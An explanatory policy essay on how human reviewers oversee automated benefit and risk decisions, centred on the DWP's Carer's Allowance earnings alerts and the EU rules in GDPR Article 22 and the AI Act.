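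The Allegheny study found no sign of a similar problem. After the program began, the share of cases investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases at the mandatory level, the share rose for both groups and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These comparisons cover whole groups, so they could miss bias in particular kinds of case.

### Measuring review in real offices

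An agency cannot tell how many errors its reviewers catch from how often they agree with the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is worrying, but even a perfect reviewer could have the same agreement rate. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would reject the other 50 and so agree 95% of the time. A reviewer who rejected 50 cases at random would also agree 95% of the time, but would catch only two or three errors and overturn about 47 correct decisions.

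Airport security uses a more direct test. Software adds images of fictional weapons to some X-ray scans and tells the screener afterwards whether they spotted the threat. A benefits agency could similarly put test cases with known errors into its review queue and count how many of them the staff correct. This would measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error it thought to include. To find other kinds, the agency would need random checks like those that German tax law requires.

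Surveys and interviews can show why reviewers leave errors uncorrected. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they received. The rules allowed advisers to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An experiment that let participants choose freely would miss this pressure from managers. Surveys and interviews are less useful for estimating how many errors reviewers catch, because reviewers don't know about the ones they missed.

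Employers' interests can also influence how staff review automated decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Letting reviewers overrule a system does little for applicants if reviewers use that power mainly to serve the employer.

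The EDPS also recommends having a second person check important decisions. Working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's research, but each pair shared a display and an aid. Two reviewers might do better if each decides before seeing the other's answer, as the EDPS suggests for some settings.

### Carer's Allowance and the unread alerts

Even an excellent reviewer cannot correct a case they never see. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays Carer's Allowance to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) reports that in late 2024 the allowance was £81.90 a week for carers who earned no more than £151 a week after deductions. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole payment for that week. A carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year would gain £52 in wages and owe the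 department about £4,260. If somebody noticed after four weeks, the debt would be about £330.

The DWP had the data to notice overpayments of Carer's Allowance. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*, explains that since autumn 2018 software has created alerts from the payroll information employers send to HMRC. The software automatically discards some alerts, such as those where earnings are below the limit, and queues the rest for staff.

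Staff are necessary because an alert does not prove that a carer was overpaid. The carer may already have reported the change, or may have work expenses that bring their earnings below the limit. In 2022–23, staff investigated 50,000 cases and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, or about a quarter. If the department had automatically demanded money after every alert, it would have been wrong in most cases.

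But from 2020–21 to 2023–24, staff processed only about half of the alerts. The DWP had justified the software as a way to save money, and in its business case it asked for enough staff to handle 50%. Government auditors later found that this was enough to meet the department's savings targets. *Davey* (2024), a Liberal Democrat press release, quotes the National Audit Office as finding that the number of staff investigating earnings alerts fell from 71 to 61 full-time equivalents in two years.

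### How the queue chose which carers to check

An algorithm ordered the queue by the type of alert and how often the carer was paid. It did not take into account how far earnings exceeded the limit or how much they varied. If nobody dealt with an alert within 187 days, the system deleted it, unless another alert for the same carer arrived and restarted the 187-day period. An alert could therefore stay in the queue indefinitely without reaching the top, and Sayce heard of one that had been there for over five years. Staff had to finish the case the system assigned them before taking another, so they could not deal with similar cases together.

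The department meant the algorithm to put the most productive alerts first. If the algorithm had worked, processing more of the queue should have lowered the share of processed alerts that revealed an overpayment. For example, if 25,000 of 100,000 alerts pointed to real overpayments, perfect ordering would put all of them in the first 50,000, for a success rate of 50%. Processing 76,000 would find no more, and the rate would fall to 33%. With random ordering, the rate would stay at 25% however many alerts were processed.

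In 2024–25 the DWP raised the share of alerts it processed to 76%, and the success rate stayed about the same. Sayce took this as evidence that the algorithm had not been picking the best alerts. The steady rate also suggests that the unprocessed alerts were about as likely as the others to reveal an overpayment. If so, the department left roughly another 12,600 overpayments unexamined in 2022–23, although it may have found some of them later.

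Outstanding Carer's Allowance debt grew from £150.2 million in 2018–19 to £251.7 million in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office. Over the same period, the number of people in debt rose from about 80,000 to 137,000. Unread alerts cannot explain all of this growth, because the totals include overpayments with other causes and checking more alerts also uncovers more debt. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that the department was finding them earlier. But in 2023–24 it still identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, and many of those debts must have grown for most of a year or longer.

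The government has since funded the DWP to process every new alert in 2025–26 and clear the backlog. Staff can now review cases they would once have left, but their decisions also depend on the rules they apply. The regulations allow the department to average earnings that vary, but in 2020 it issued guidance so restrictive that staff told Sayce averaging almost never happened. For example, a carer who earned £130 and £160 in alternate weeks would average £145, under the £151 limit, but without averaging would lose the allowance every second week. Averaging would prevent that loss, although under Robodebt it created false debts.

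In April 2026, a minister told the UK Parliament (2026) how the government would reassess cases affected by the faulty guidance. MoneySavingExpert's *Carer's Allowance* (2025) reports that the government is reviewing more than 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. In these cases, a debt could be wrong even if the payroll data was right and the caseworker was careful.

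### What EU law requires

Two EU laws regulate human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as is common with benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

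The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole if an agency can avoid the article by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities have partly closed it with guidance that a token check does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

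The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says it is a mistake to assume that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Its example is a program that police in Durham, England, used to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the program. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It also cites the UK's 2020 school exam grades, which were adjusted by an algorithm that an external advisory group had no power to change.

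The EU's AI Act is more specific about what reviewers need, but it covers only AI, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it.

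These two articles did not yet apply in late 2026 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, had postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as benefit eligibility | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

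The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so Article 22 still applies in the meantime. Article 22 also covers simpler programs that only follow rules written by people, like those the Swedish agencies used. These programs generally fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI, even though they can make the same kinds of mistake.

Of the four conditions, Article 13 mainly helps with knowing the system's reasons, and Article 14 with having the authority to overrule it. Another article requires organisations to give oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and to support them. None of these articles sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, so an agency could buy a well-documented system with a prominent override button and still give its staff two minutes for each decision.

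### What the caseworker must see and what the claimant must be told

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the organisation and its staff, but claimants need information too. A caseworker needs to know where the system tends to fail to decide how much to rely on it, whereas a claimant mostly needs to know which facts about them the agency used, so that they can point out any that are wrong. The table applies this distinction to Carer's Allowance.

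| | The caseworker must see | The carer must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Pay records, any gaps in them, and what the carer has already reported | Which earnings the department counted, and for which weeks |
| Rules | How the regulations treat varying pay and expenses | The averaging period, and which expenses it accepted or refused |
| Reliability | How often this kind of alert turns out to be mistaken | That an alert alone does not prove an overpayment |
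| Correction | How to close the alert or change the decision | How to challenge the result, by when, and with what evidence |

Sayce found that the government told carers on its website that it might average their earnings, but not over what period. The department also did not tell them which of their expenses it had allowed, so they could not easily work out whether a debt was correct.

Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough. A caseworker would need more than this, because they also have to judge whether the method suits the case.

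The timing also differs, since a caseworker needs the information when reviewing the case but a carer can use it before a debt builds up. In summer 2024 the DWP tried texting carers when an alert suggested they had earned too much. It sent over 3,500 messages, heard back from nearly 2,000 people and identified about 2,500 overpayments. The department considered the trial inefficient because it took so much staff time, but has continued to test text alerts.
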